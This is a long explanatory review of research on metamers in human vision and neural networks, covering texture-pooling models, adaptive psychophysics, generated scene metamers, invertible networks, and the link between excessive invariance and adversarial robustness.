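In 2011 Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli estimated this value at about 0.5 for a model that pools texture statistics. As Wallis and colleagues explain, the result attracted attention because cells in V2, the second area of the visual cortex, have about the same scaling. A purely visual test therefore seemed to have identified the brain area where the information disappears. The estimate also agrees with Bouma's Law, a rule about crowding, which is the difficulty of identifying an object at the edge of vision when other objects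 are nearby. Under this rule, other objects interfere when they are within about half the object's distance from the point of gaze.

However, the participants in 2011 compared only synthetic images with each other and never saw the original photographs. Wallis and colleagues point out that a model can pass this kind of test very easily. Two samples of white noise with the same mean and contrast as a landscape would be hard to tell apart, but nobody would mistake either for the landscape. *Metamers of the ventral stream revisited* also calls for comparisons with real scenes and criticizes the 2011 task for relying heavily on working memory.

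Wallis and colleagues tested the same model with both kinds of comparison. Eight people, two of them authors, saw three images in succession and picked the odd one out, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Ten of the 20 photographs were "scene-like", with more buildings, faces, text and long edges. The other ten were "texture-like", with more grass, leaves, gravel or fur. These are the estimates of critical scaling, with 95 per cent credible intervals:

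| Comparison | Scene-like photographs | Texture-like photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic images | 0.28 (0.21–0.36) | 0.37 (0.27–0.50) |
| Photograph and synthetic image | 0.22 (0.18–0.27) | 0.36 (0.29–0.43) |

When people could see the photograph, scene-like images needed regions less than half as wide as the 2011 result suggested. The regions may need to be even smaller, because people could still tell the scene-like images from the photographs at a scaling of 0.25, the smallest the researchers could use. A single image at that scaling took about 35 hours to generate.

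If the visual system averages over regions whose size doesn't depend on the image, one scaling has to work for every photograph. That scaling can be no larger than the smallest estimate for any photograph. For two photographs the estimate was only about 0.14, which is no larger than the scaling of cells in V1, the first area of the visual cortex. With regions this small, a synthetic image has to stay very close to the original, so we can learn little from the model about what later areas discard.

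Poor matches could also have produced this result. The search had matched scene-like photographs less closely, with an average squared error of 0.11 on a normalised scale, against 0.01 for texture-like ones. After the researchers excluded the four worst scene-like photographs, the two groups had similar errors, but the critical scaling was still 0.24 for scenes and 0.36 for textures.

A second experiment tested the effect of image content more directly. The researchers replaced a circular patch of each photograph, always centred 6 degrees from the point of gaze, with synthetic texture. When the patch covered something like brickwork or grass, four observers (again including two authors) did little better than chance, even when its radius was nearly 5 degrees and its edge almost reached the point of gaze. When the patch covered a scene-like region, they readily detected the three largest of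 the four patch sizes.

The team also built a model from the texture features of VGG-19, and people could again tell its images from the photographs, more easily for scenes than for textures. Wallis and colleagues suspect that human vision groups edges and surfaces into objects, which none of these models does explicitly. A better model might average over large areas of gravel but keep a street sign intact.

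### How the comparison changes the answer

William Broderick and colleagues tested two models with simpler statistics in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system*. One averages only brightness. The other, the energy model, also averages the strength of the pattern at four orientations and six sizes, which gives 25 statistics per region.

Eight people viewed versions of 20 photographs on a display that filled 53.6 by 42.2 degrees of their visual field. Each trial showed an image for 200 milliseconds, a blank screen for 500 milliseconds, and then the image again with its left or right half changed. The participant said which half had changed. The researchers varied which images people compared and which image the search for a metamer started from.

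| Model | Images compared | Search started from | Critical scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Photograph and synthetic image | Noise | 0.017 |
| Energy | Photograph and synthetic image | Noise | 0.065 |
| Energy | Photograph and synthetic image | Another photograph | 0.068 |
| Energy | Two synthetic images | Other photographs | 0.114 |
| Energy | Two synthetic images | Noise | 0.252 |

For the energy model, the estimate varies almost fourfold depending on the comparison and the starting image. At 10 degrees from the point of gaze, the estimated region width ranges from 0.65 to 2.5 degrees. For the brightness model, the one person who compared two synthetic images could not tell them apart at any scaling, so the table has no value for that comparison.

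Metamers that start from different samples of noise, like the first two Einsteins, differ mostly in ways that people cannot see. Metamers that start from different photographs can keep visible traces of those photographs, such as the lines between tiles or a set of power lines. Only one person, an author, completed the comparisons of metamers that started from photographs, so those two values are less certain than the others.

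Comparing each synthetic image with the original photograph is a safer test of a model than comparing synthetic images only with each other. Two synthetic images that both look exactly like the photograph should also look like each other, but two that look alike need not resemble the photograph. A researcher who compares only synthetic images may conclude that the model ignores the same things as people, when in fact the search failed to produce a visible difference between those images.

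Wallis and colleagues found that critical scaling depended on the photograph, whereas Broderick and colleagues found that it varied little. In the later study, the photograph's content mainly affected how well people could tell the images apart once the regions had passed the critical size. People barely beat chance on a soft, cloud-like picture of a llama, even with the largest regions, and did best on the sharp edges of New York buildings. The two results may not conflict, because the studies used different image statistics. Critical scaling could be similar across most photographs for the energy model even if it is not for a texture model.

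### Steering the search with people's answers

The researchers in these experiments generated all their images before testing anyone. *MAME* (multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration), a 2025 preprint with a journal version from August 2026, describes a search that uses participants' answers to adjust the images during the experiment. Mina Kamao and colleagues start from a photograph and change it more when a participant misses the change and less when the participant sees it.

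Kamao and colleagues derived the directions of change from an adversarially trained ResNet50, which they chose because earlier work had found its metamers closer to human ones. They calculated Gram matrices for 1,000 photographs at the first convolutional layer, an intermediate layer and the final averaging layer. They then used independent component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce the variation among these matrices to 100 separate patterns, called components, for each layer. They kept the three components that explained the most variation at each layer and explored each one in both directions.

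Each trial worked as follows:

1. The program took a photograph and used 50 steps of gradient descent to move one component by an amount t, while trying to keep the layer's other components unchanged.
2. The participant looked at a central point and saw the original and the altered image in random order, followed by one of the two again. Each appeared for 200 milliseconds.
3. The participant said whether the last image matched the first or the second.
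4. After two correct answers in a row, the program reduced t for that condition. After any error, it increased t.

This rule settles at the point where increases and decreases are equally likely. If the chance of a correct answer is p, the chance of two in a row is p², which equals ½ when p ≈ 0.707. The threshold is therefore the size of change at which people are right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

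Eight people took part, each over two days. The images were 4 degrees wide and appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees from the point of gaze, and an eye tracker identified trials in which a participant looked away. Combining three layers, three components, two directions and three distances gave 54 conditions, and each participant completed 25 trials per condition. The researchers used 614 photographs so that participants could not memorise them.

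| Layer | Threshold at 4 degrees | At 8 degrees | At 12 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 50.7 | 67.5 | 70.8 |
| Intermediate | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Final averaging | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The change in a component is measured in standard deviations of that component across the 1,000 photographs. At the first layer, a component had to change by about 50 standard deviations before people reliably noticed, compared with about a sixth of a standard deviation at the last layer.

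These numbers exaggerate the contrast, because the components account for much more of the variation at some layers than at others. So Kamao and colleagues also measured how much the images at threshold differed from their originals, using the contrast of the difference image and three measures of visual similarity. By all four measures, people tolerated the largest changes along the first layer's directions. The team concludes that the network's low-level features align less well with human vision than its high-level ones. One possible reason is that the first layer's filters cover only 7 by 7 pixels and miss coarse variation.

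The experiment used a single network and tested three directions per layer, from a very large space of possible directions. Kamao and colleagues note that directions estimated from many photographs may not suit early vision well if what people notice at that stage depends on the particular image.

The Gram matrix also discards different amounts of information at different layers. At the first layer, it discards every feature's position. The final averaging layer has only one value per channel, so there are no positions to discard. Its Gram matrix contains the square of each activation, and since no activation is negative, the activations can be recovered from their squares. Some of the difference between layers could therefore come from using the Gram matrix and not from the features.

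### Why early and late layers can both be the worst

Feather and colleagues found that people easily recognised metamers from early stages and struggled with those from late ones, which seems to be the reverse of this result. But their recognition test changes what a stage ignores and measures whether people can still recognise the image, whereas *MAME* changes what a layer responds to and measures whether people notice. The altered images in *MAME* are therefore no longer metamers for that layer.

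The earlier toy example of birds and boats, where s is shape and t is texture, shows how both results can hold. Let a third number, g, stand for fine grain, which people cannot see. An early stage keeps all three numbers, and a late stage keeps only the sum s + t. The reference is the bird (s, t, g) = (1, 1, 0).

| New image (s, t, g) | Early stage | Late stage | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Response changes | Same response | See no difference |
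| (2, 1, 0) | Response changes | Response changes | See a different-looking bird |
| (−1, 3, 0) | Response changes | Same response | See a boat |

The early stage passes the recognition test because no other image matches the reference there. But it responds to grain that people cannot see, so an experiment like *MAME* could find a very high threshold. The late stage responds to changes that people notice, which gives a low threshold, but it fails the recognition test because it represents the boat and the bird identically.

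*MAME* measured whether people noticed fairly small changes to a photograph at the edge of vision, while Feather and colleagues asked people to name images that had started as noise. *MAME* also used only an adversarially trained network, the kind whose late-stage metamers people recognised best in the 2023 study.

### Scenes that people accept as the same

After looking around a room, people remember what kind of room it was and some of what was in it, but not every detail. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (January 2026), Ritik Raina and colleagues generate scenes that people may accept as the one they have just explored. They call a generated scene a metamer if a participant judges it to be the same as the original. Unlike the definition of a model metamer, this definition does not require any network's activations to match.

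MetamerGen adapts the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to work from two versions of a scene, one sharp and one blurred. DINOv2, a network trained without labels, divides the sharp image into a 32 by 32 grid of patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. MetamerGen keeps only the lists for patches that the viewer looked at directly. It also receives DINOv2's representation of the whole blurred image, which stands in for peripheral vision. It then uses both to generate a complete, sharp scene, filling in plausible detail where the viewer did not look.

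The main experiment had 45 participants and 300 trials. Each participant looked freely around a scene until an eye tracker had counted 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 fixations, which are the pauses between eye movements. The screen then went blank for five seconds while MetamerGen generated a new version of the scene from that person's fixations. A second image, either the original or the new version, appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant answered "same" or "different". The researchers left out scenes with people, text or clocks because diffusion models draw these with flaws that would have revealed which images were generated.

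Participants answered "same" to 29.4 per cent of the scenes generated using places where a person had looked. Twelve other people saw versions based on randomly chosen locations and answered "same" to 27.7 per cent. The difference was not significant (p = 0.24).

A "same" answer in one trial is much weaker evidence than a threshold from repeated trials, because people sometimes forget, guess or miss a change they could have seen. The rate of "same" answers for generated scenes also needs to be compared with the rate for unaltered originals. If people said "same" to 90 per cent of the originals, for example, a rate of 29.4 per cent for the generated scenes would mean that people could usually tell them from the originals.

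Raina and colleagues then looked for features that predicted people's answers. People said "same" more often when the generated scene was closer to the original in the early, middle and late layers of an AlexNet trained on blurred images, and when its surfaces appeared at similar relative distances. The clearest high-level predictor was DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgements. Surprisingly, people also said "same" more often when the generated scene had stronger fine texture than the original, perhaps because crisper boundaries made it look more real.

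These relationships are weak. The best combination of features explained about 4 per cent of the variation in the answers (R² = 0.039). The results show which kinds of similarity tend to help, but they cannot predict whether a particular person will accept a particular scene.

In a further experiment with ten people, the researchers removed either the blurred scene or the fixated patches before generating the image, which showed more clearly what the system needs.

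| Information given to MetamerGen | "Same" answers |
|---|---|
| Blurred scene and fixated patches | 54.5% |
| Blurred scene only | 45.8% |
| Fixated patches only | 8.4% |

The blurred scene contributed far more than the fixated patches, because without it MetamerGen reproduced the details a person had looked at but invented a different setting around them. The full system scored 54.5 per cent in this experiment, compared with 29.4 per cent in the main one. The small group of participants may have differed from the first group, or seeing obviously wrong scenes may have made people more willing to accept the better ones. Either way, the rate depends on more than the generated scene.

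## What metamers show about invariance and sensitivity

A simple counting argument proves, without a search, that the late stages of a network have metamers. It doesn't show whether a photograph's metamers are similar photographs, pictures of other objects or noise. People and a network could discard equal amounts of information and still have completely different kinds of metamers.

### Why metamers must exist

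A digital image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each at one of 256 levels, so there are 2 to the power of 1,204,224 possible images. Near the end of ResNet50, an averaging step outputs 2,048 numbers, each typically stored in 32 bits, so it can produce at most 2 to the power of 65,536 different lists of activations. Even if the possible images were divided equally among these lists, 2 to the power of 1,138,688 images would share each one.

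The same conclusion holds if pixel values can vary continuously, because a continuous function with fewer independent outputs than inputs must map some different inputs to the same output. If a stage has at least as many outputs as inputs, as ResNet50's first layer does, counting them doesn't show whether different inputs share an output.

In real networks, a search finds noise images with the same activations as a photograph of a bird. This is informative because it isn't inevitable, even though nearly all possible images look like noise. A network with as few outputs as ResNet50 could give a bird's activations only to other pictures of birds, and respond to every noise image with activations that no photograph produces. Such a network would pass the recognition test.

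### Nearby and distant metamers

Invariance can be studied using only tiny changes to an image. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of each activation with respect to each pixel. A tiny change v alters the activations by about Jv, and the network is locally invariant to v if Jv = 0. A metamer search instead compares whole images, which may differ greatly.

A network can have distant metamers without any local invariance. For example, a stage that turns a single number x into x³ − 3x outputs 0 for the inputs 0, √3 and −√3, so these inputs are metamers. But the derivative is −3 at 0 and 6 at the other two, so a small change to any of them alters the output. Conversely, a stage that computes x³ has a derivative of 0 at x = 0, yet no two inputs produce the same output.

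*MAME* describes earlier studies that calculated the small distortions to which a model is most and least sensitive, then compared the model's sensitivity with people's. In one of them, models that imitate early stages of vision matched people better than standard convolutional networks did. These experiments test only small changes to a photograph, so they could not find an image of noise, very different from the photograph, that the network represents as a bird.

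### Keeping information without using it

A network can also ignore a difference in its decision while keeping it in its activations. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an image classifier that can run backwards from its last convolutional layer to recover the original image. Each block splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and computes

(a, b) → (b, a + F(b)),

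where F is an ordinary group of convolutions and ReLUs. To go backwards, the computer takes b from the first half of the output, calculates F(b) again and subtracts it from the second half.

Suppose F(b) = ReLU(b − 4) and the block receives (a, b) = (3, 5). F(5) is 1, so the block outputs (5, 4). We can recover the input from this output, since b is 5 and a is 4 − F(5) = 3. F alone loses information, because it gives 0 for every b up to 4, but the block doesn't, because it also passes on b. Ordinary networks also lose information when they shrink an image by pooling. The i-RevNet instead moves the four values in each two-by-two square into four separate channels.

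An i-RevNet with 29 million adjustable weights mislabelled 26.7 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs. A ResNet50 with 26 million weights mislabelled 24.7 per cent, as did a larger i-RevNet with 181 million. When the team ran the smaller i-RevNet backwards, the recovered photographs differed from the originals by only about three parts in a million.

Up to its last convolutional layer, an i-RevNet has no exact metamers except the reference image itself. After that layer, it averages each channel over 49 positions, which reduces 150,528 numbers to 3,072, and uses these averages to score the 1,000 labels. Its decision is therefore invariant to a huge number of image changes, all of which alter the representation before the averaging.

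An i-RevNet does shrink many differences, however. For a typical photograph, the researchers calculated how strongly the network stretches small changes in each direction. The strongest 1,000 directions accounted for 80 per cent of the sum of the squared stretching factors, and the strongest 10,000 for 97 per cent. The other 140,528 directions accounted for the remaining 3 per cent, so a typical change in one of them moves the activations about a sixtieth as far as an equally large change in one of the strongest 1,000.

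This matters for the metamer test because a pixel search never matches activations exactly. An image could differ visibly from the photograph in the weak directions and still match its activations to within a few per cent. An approximate match therefore doesn't show whether the network has discarded a difference or only shrunk it.

### Too little sensitivity and too much

If people put a metamer in a different category from its reference, the network is not sensitive enough to the difference between them. An adversarial example shows the opposite failure, because the network changes its answer when people see no reason to. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, point out that if the adversarial change can be any size, the same image can show both failures, depending on which image it is compared with.

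After adversarial training, the earlier network computed s + t, where s is shape and t is texture. It gives 1.1 both for the photograph of a bird, (1, 0.1), and for (−1, 2.1), which people call a boat. The second image has a different shape from the bird, but the network's output is the same. The second image differs from an ordinary photograph of a boat, (−1, −0.1), only in texture, yet the network wrongly changes its answer from "boat" to "bird".

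Adversarial examples usually have to stay close to the photograph. Under that limit, a network can be too invariant without being too sensitive. The s + t network, for example, resists small changes in texture but still fails the metamer test.

A network can also pass the metamer test without being robust. Suppose its last stage outputs both s and t, and a classifier answers "bird" if s + 10t is positive. No other image produces the same pair of outputs as the photograph, so the stage passes the test. But lowering the bird's texture by 0.3, which people do not notice, changes the answer to "boat".

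### Starting from an image of another class

Some searches look for a match while keeping the image close to a photograph of something else. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a method by Sara Sabour and colleagues that adjusts the pixels of one photograph, each by no more than a fixed limit, until its activations at a chosen stage resemble those of a second photograph from another class. Other researchers call the results feature adversaries. The method worked on four networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The altered photograph still looked like the original, but when Sabour and colleagues turned its activations back into an image, that image resembled the second photograph.

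A feature adversary shows both failures at once, because a slight change to a photograph moves its activations far from their original values and makes them nearly match those of a picture that people see as something else. But a network can have no feature adversaries and still have metamers that people misname. In the toy example, the standard network computes s + 10t, so raising the boat's texture by 0.4 matches the bird's score of 2. For the adversarially trained network, the boat scores −1.1 and the bird 1.1. If neither s nor t may change by more than 0.5, the boat cannot match the bird, but (−1, 2.1) is still a metamer of the bird. The search from noise that Feather and colleagues use can find such distant matches.

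*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) introduces a method that gradually changes one photograph towards another while keeping the network's confidence in the first one's label high. Confidence is a single number, so at each point, to a first approximation, only one direction out of 150,528 changes it. At each step, the method finds the direction to the second photograph, removes the part that would change the confidence, and moves the image slightly along what remains.

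For the standard toy network, the bird is (1, 0.1) and the boat is (−1, −0.1), so the direction from bird to boat is (−2, −0.2). Removing the part that would change the network's score, s + 10t, leaves about (−1.96, 0.20). Adding this to the bird gives (−0.96, 0.30), which people call a boat, although the network gives it the same score as the bird. The same procedure on the adversarially trained network ends at (0.1, 1), which people would still call a bird, but only barely.

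In common vision networks, such walks reached images of arbitrary other classes. The paper also reports that confidence stayed high along the straight line from the first photograph to the end of the walk. These images therefore belong to large connected regions rather than being isolated errors. They are not necessarily model metamers, because the method controls only the confidence and lets the other activations change.

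### Excessive invariance

In a 2018 study, Jacobsen and Behrmann used an invertible network to swap the content of photographs without any search. They modified the i-RevNet so that its first 1,000 outputs were the scores, called logits, for the 1,000 labels. Running the network backwards from all its outputs recovered the image. The network misclassified 29.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs, about the same as VGG-19 (28.7 per cent) and ResNet18 (30.4 per cent).

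The researchers combined all 1,000 logits from one photograph with the remaining outputs from a second, then ran the invertible network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them the first photograph's label with exactly the same confidence. A gradient search found similar but approximate matches for an ordinary ResNet152, so the problem also occurs in networks that are not invertible.

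Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training objective. It trains the network to put enough information in the logits to predict the label, but doesn't penalise it for leaving out other useful information. If a single feature predicts every training label, the network can do well on this objective without using any others.

To test this, the researchers added such a feature to MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single bright pixel at the edge indicated the digit. In another, each digit had its own kind of background texture. The networks made almost no errors on the training images. The researchers then removed the pixel or shuffled the textures.

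They also tried a remedy. A second classifier tries to guess the digit from the outputs other than the logits, and training adjusts the network to make that classifier fail. The network then has to move everything that identifies the digit into the logits. These are the error rates after the change:

| Change to the images | ResNet, usual training | Invertible network, usual training | Invertible network, with remedy |
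|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel removed | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Textures shuffled | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of almost 38 percentage points for the pixel version, but the two networks they compare also differ in architecture. Within the invertible network, the remedy reduced errors substantially, by about 22 points for the pixel version and 14 for the textures. The network still misread more than a third of the digits in one test and more than half in the other.

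### A trade-off on handwritten digits

Making a network less sensitive to small changes can make it too invariant. Jacobsen (2019) reported this problem in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explained in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* when it has to happen.

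Adversarial training requires a network to give the same answer for every image within some distance of a photograph. But simple pixel distances don't match how similar images look to people. Suppose the nearest image that people call a boat is at distance 1 from a photograph of a bird, while some images at distance 3 still look like the bird. No single limit prevents both kinds of error, because a network robust up to distance 0.9 may still misclassify the birds at distance 3, and one robust up to distance 3 gets those right but must also call the boat a bird.

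A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it placed every image of the same class closer than any image of another class. Finding such a measure is as hard as solving the original task, because anyone who had it could classify images perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

To create test images, the researchers took an MNIST digit and found the most similar digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They changed the first digit to look more like the second, within a limit. They made 100 images for each of three limits, and one researcher altered other digits by hand. Forty people classified these images, mixed with ordinary digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label.

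When the program tried to change as few pixels as possible, 55 of the 100 images got a new label, with an average of 26 pixels changed. Only 21 images got a new label when it could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 37 did when the limit was 0.4. The table shows how often three networks agreed with people about these relabelled images.

| Change | No defence | Adversarially trained, up to 0.3 per pixel | Adversarially trained, total length up to 2 |
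|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (55 images) | 80% | 56% | 27% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel (21 images) | 33% | 0% | 5% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel (37 images) | 51% | 16% | 19% |

The undefended network did best in every row. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few images, but a further test showed the same pattern. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with larger and larger limits, and the more robust ones agreed with people less.

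They also tested another team's network, which was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label for 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On all 100 images made with that limit, the network gave the digit's original label for 96 per cent but agreed with people on only 63 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 60). On the 50 altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12 per cent. The guarantee was correct, but it covered changes that turned one digit into another.

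Such networks can still score well on ordinary digits because simple features predict the labels in MNIST. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect that number. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than the undefended network.

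### Why photographs gave a different result

Adversarial training made metamers of photographs easier to recognise. This need not contradict the result for digits, because the two experiments measured different things. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether a network kept its final label after a limited change to the image, while Feather and colleagues matched all the activations at a stage and allowed any change. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, also found that the activations of robust networks retain enough information to recover an approximate image. Tramèr and colleagues accept that result and note that their own argument applies only to the network's decisions.

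The size of the changes probably matters too. The 2023 experiments on photographs limited changes to four or eight brightness levels per value, or about 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 for the digits. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple using a change of length 19. If they measured it on the same scale, that is more than six times the limit of 3 used to train some of the robust networks, and training with that limit would not require a network to call the pineapple a goldfinch. Smaller limits are not necessarily safe, though, since on digits even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

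In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani and colleagues measured both kinds of change for the same 77 output units of a robust ResNet50. Their search for invariance, described earlier, moved images an average distance of 271 in pixels while reducing the unit's activation by 34 per cent. They then reversed the goals and searched for the smallest changes that would suppress the unit. A distance of only 72 was enough to reduce activation by 111 per cent, taking it below zero. The same units therefore tolerated some large changes but were very sensitive to some much smaller ones, so a single number for robustness cannot describe both.

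### Do unnatural images matter?

Networks usually work with photographs, and few photographs look like the noise in late-stage metamers. Feather and colleagues point out that networks resemble people in many experiments with natural images and sounds. A critic could reasonably say that a failure on noise doesn't matter in practice.

But a model of human vision has to explain more than how people recognize photographs. People can also name objects in sketches and silhouettes, and they can tell that a patch of noise is not a bear. If a network represents the noise and a photograph of a bear identically, it cannot explain how people tell them apart.

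Excessive invariance also occurs with images that don't look like noise. The images that Jacobsen and colleagues made by swapping logits looked fairly natural, and removing one pixel from their digits caused errors. Excessive invariance can also cause problems when a program uses a network as a guide. Feather and colleagues give the example of software that improves a recording by adjusting it until a network responds as it would to clean speech. The adjustments could produce a metamer that the network treats as clean speech but people hear as noise.

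The objection does hold for error rates on ordinary photographs. A metamer shows that an error is possible, but not how often a camera will produce an image that causes it.

### Private invariances in people

Each network has idiosyncratic invariances, and each person might have some too. Suppose the earlier networks were two people, A relying on shape and texture and B on shape and colour. Each would name their own metamers correctly but misname some of the other's. Even a perfect model of A would fail a recognition test if B were the participant. The test depends on people being similar enough for one person's answers to stand in for another's.

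People do not always share the same invariances. In colour vision, those who lack a class of cone accept matches that others reject. For object recognition, nobody can yet generate a person's metamers to check whether other people share them. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the idiosyncratic invariances of their networks, so a recognition system does not need to have so many. This makes it less likely that people have many of their own, but does not rule it out, because the evidence comes from networks.

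*MAME* comes closer to measuring human metamers because it uses each person's answers to find the largest change they fail to notice. Its eight participants had fairly similar thresholds, with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the average in each condition. But these figures average over several kinds of change, so they could hide a person's unusual insensitivity to just one. The experiment would also have missed any invariance unrelated to the few directions it tested.

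### Separating information instead of discarding it

The brain may recognise objects without discarding much at all, if it keeps their identity and pose separate as Feather and colleagues suggest.

The i-RevNet shows that a large image classifier can work without discarding any information until it averages its activations at the end. A linear classifier named objects more accurately from the activations of deeper layers, just as it did with a ResNet. At the end of the network, the researchers could reduce the averaged activations to about 200 combinations before accuracy on 100 categories fell noticeably. The information needed to name objects had therefore become concentrated in a small part of the representation.

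A network must also base its decision on the right part of the information it keeps. The modified i-RevNet preserved the whole image, but most of what people see in it did not affect the network's choice of label. If the brain separates variables, that could explain why human recognition differs from a network's, but it would not reduce the difference. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether networks trained to output both identity and pose have more recognisable late-stage metamers than networks trained to output identity alone.

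### Networks that pass by copying

Any stage whose input can be recovered exactly from its output passes the metamer test, just as a stage that copies its input does. An i-RevNet with random weights would pass up to its last convolutional layer, even though it could not recognise anything. Passing is therefore informative only if the stage also does something useful. A researcher could check this by measuring how well a simple classifier identifies objects from that stage's activations.

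Failing a metamer test is more informative than passing one, but it also has limits. Feather and colleagues tested a model that represents sound by statistics averaged over time, and people could not recognise speech from its metamers. But other experiments provide considerable evidence that people use such statistics when they listen. The failure shows that the statistics are not sufficient for recognising words, but the brain may still compute them for other purposes.

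### Reading a result

The table lists what a researcher can and cannot conclude from each kind of result.

| Result | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| A stage has fewer independent outputs than inputs | It has metamers | People will fail to recognise them |
| People misname a well-matched metamer | The stage lacks information that people use to name objects | The network often fails on ordinary photographs, or the brain computes nothing similar |
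| People recognise every metamer in an experiment | The search found no such failure at that stage | No other metamer would fail, or the stage is useful for recognition |
| The derivative is zero in some direction | Tiny changes in that direction have almost no effect | Large changes in that direction have no effect |
| A network resists small adversarial changes | Its label is stable close to the photographs tested | People will recognise its distant metamers |
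| A network keeps its label when people change theirs | Its decision is too invariant to that change | Its earlier stages have lost the difference |
| A network can run backwards exactly from a stage | That stage has no exact metamers except the reference | The final decision uses the same information as people |
| Other networks misname a network's metamers | The networks do not share all their invariances | People share all of theirs with one another |
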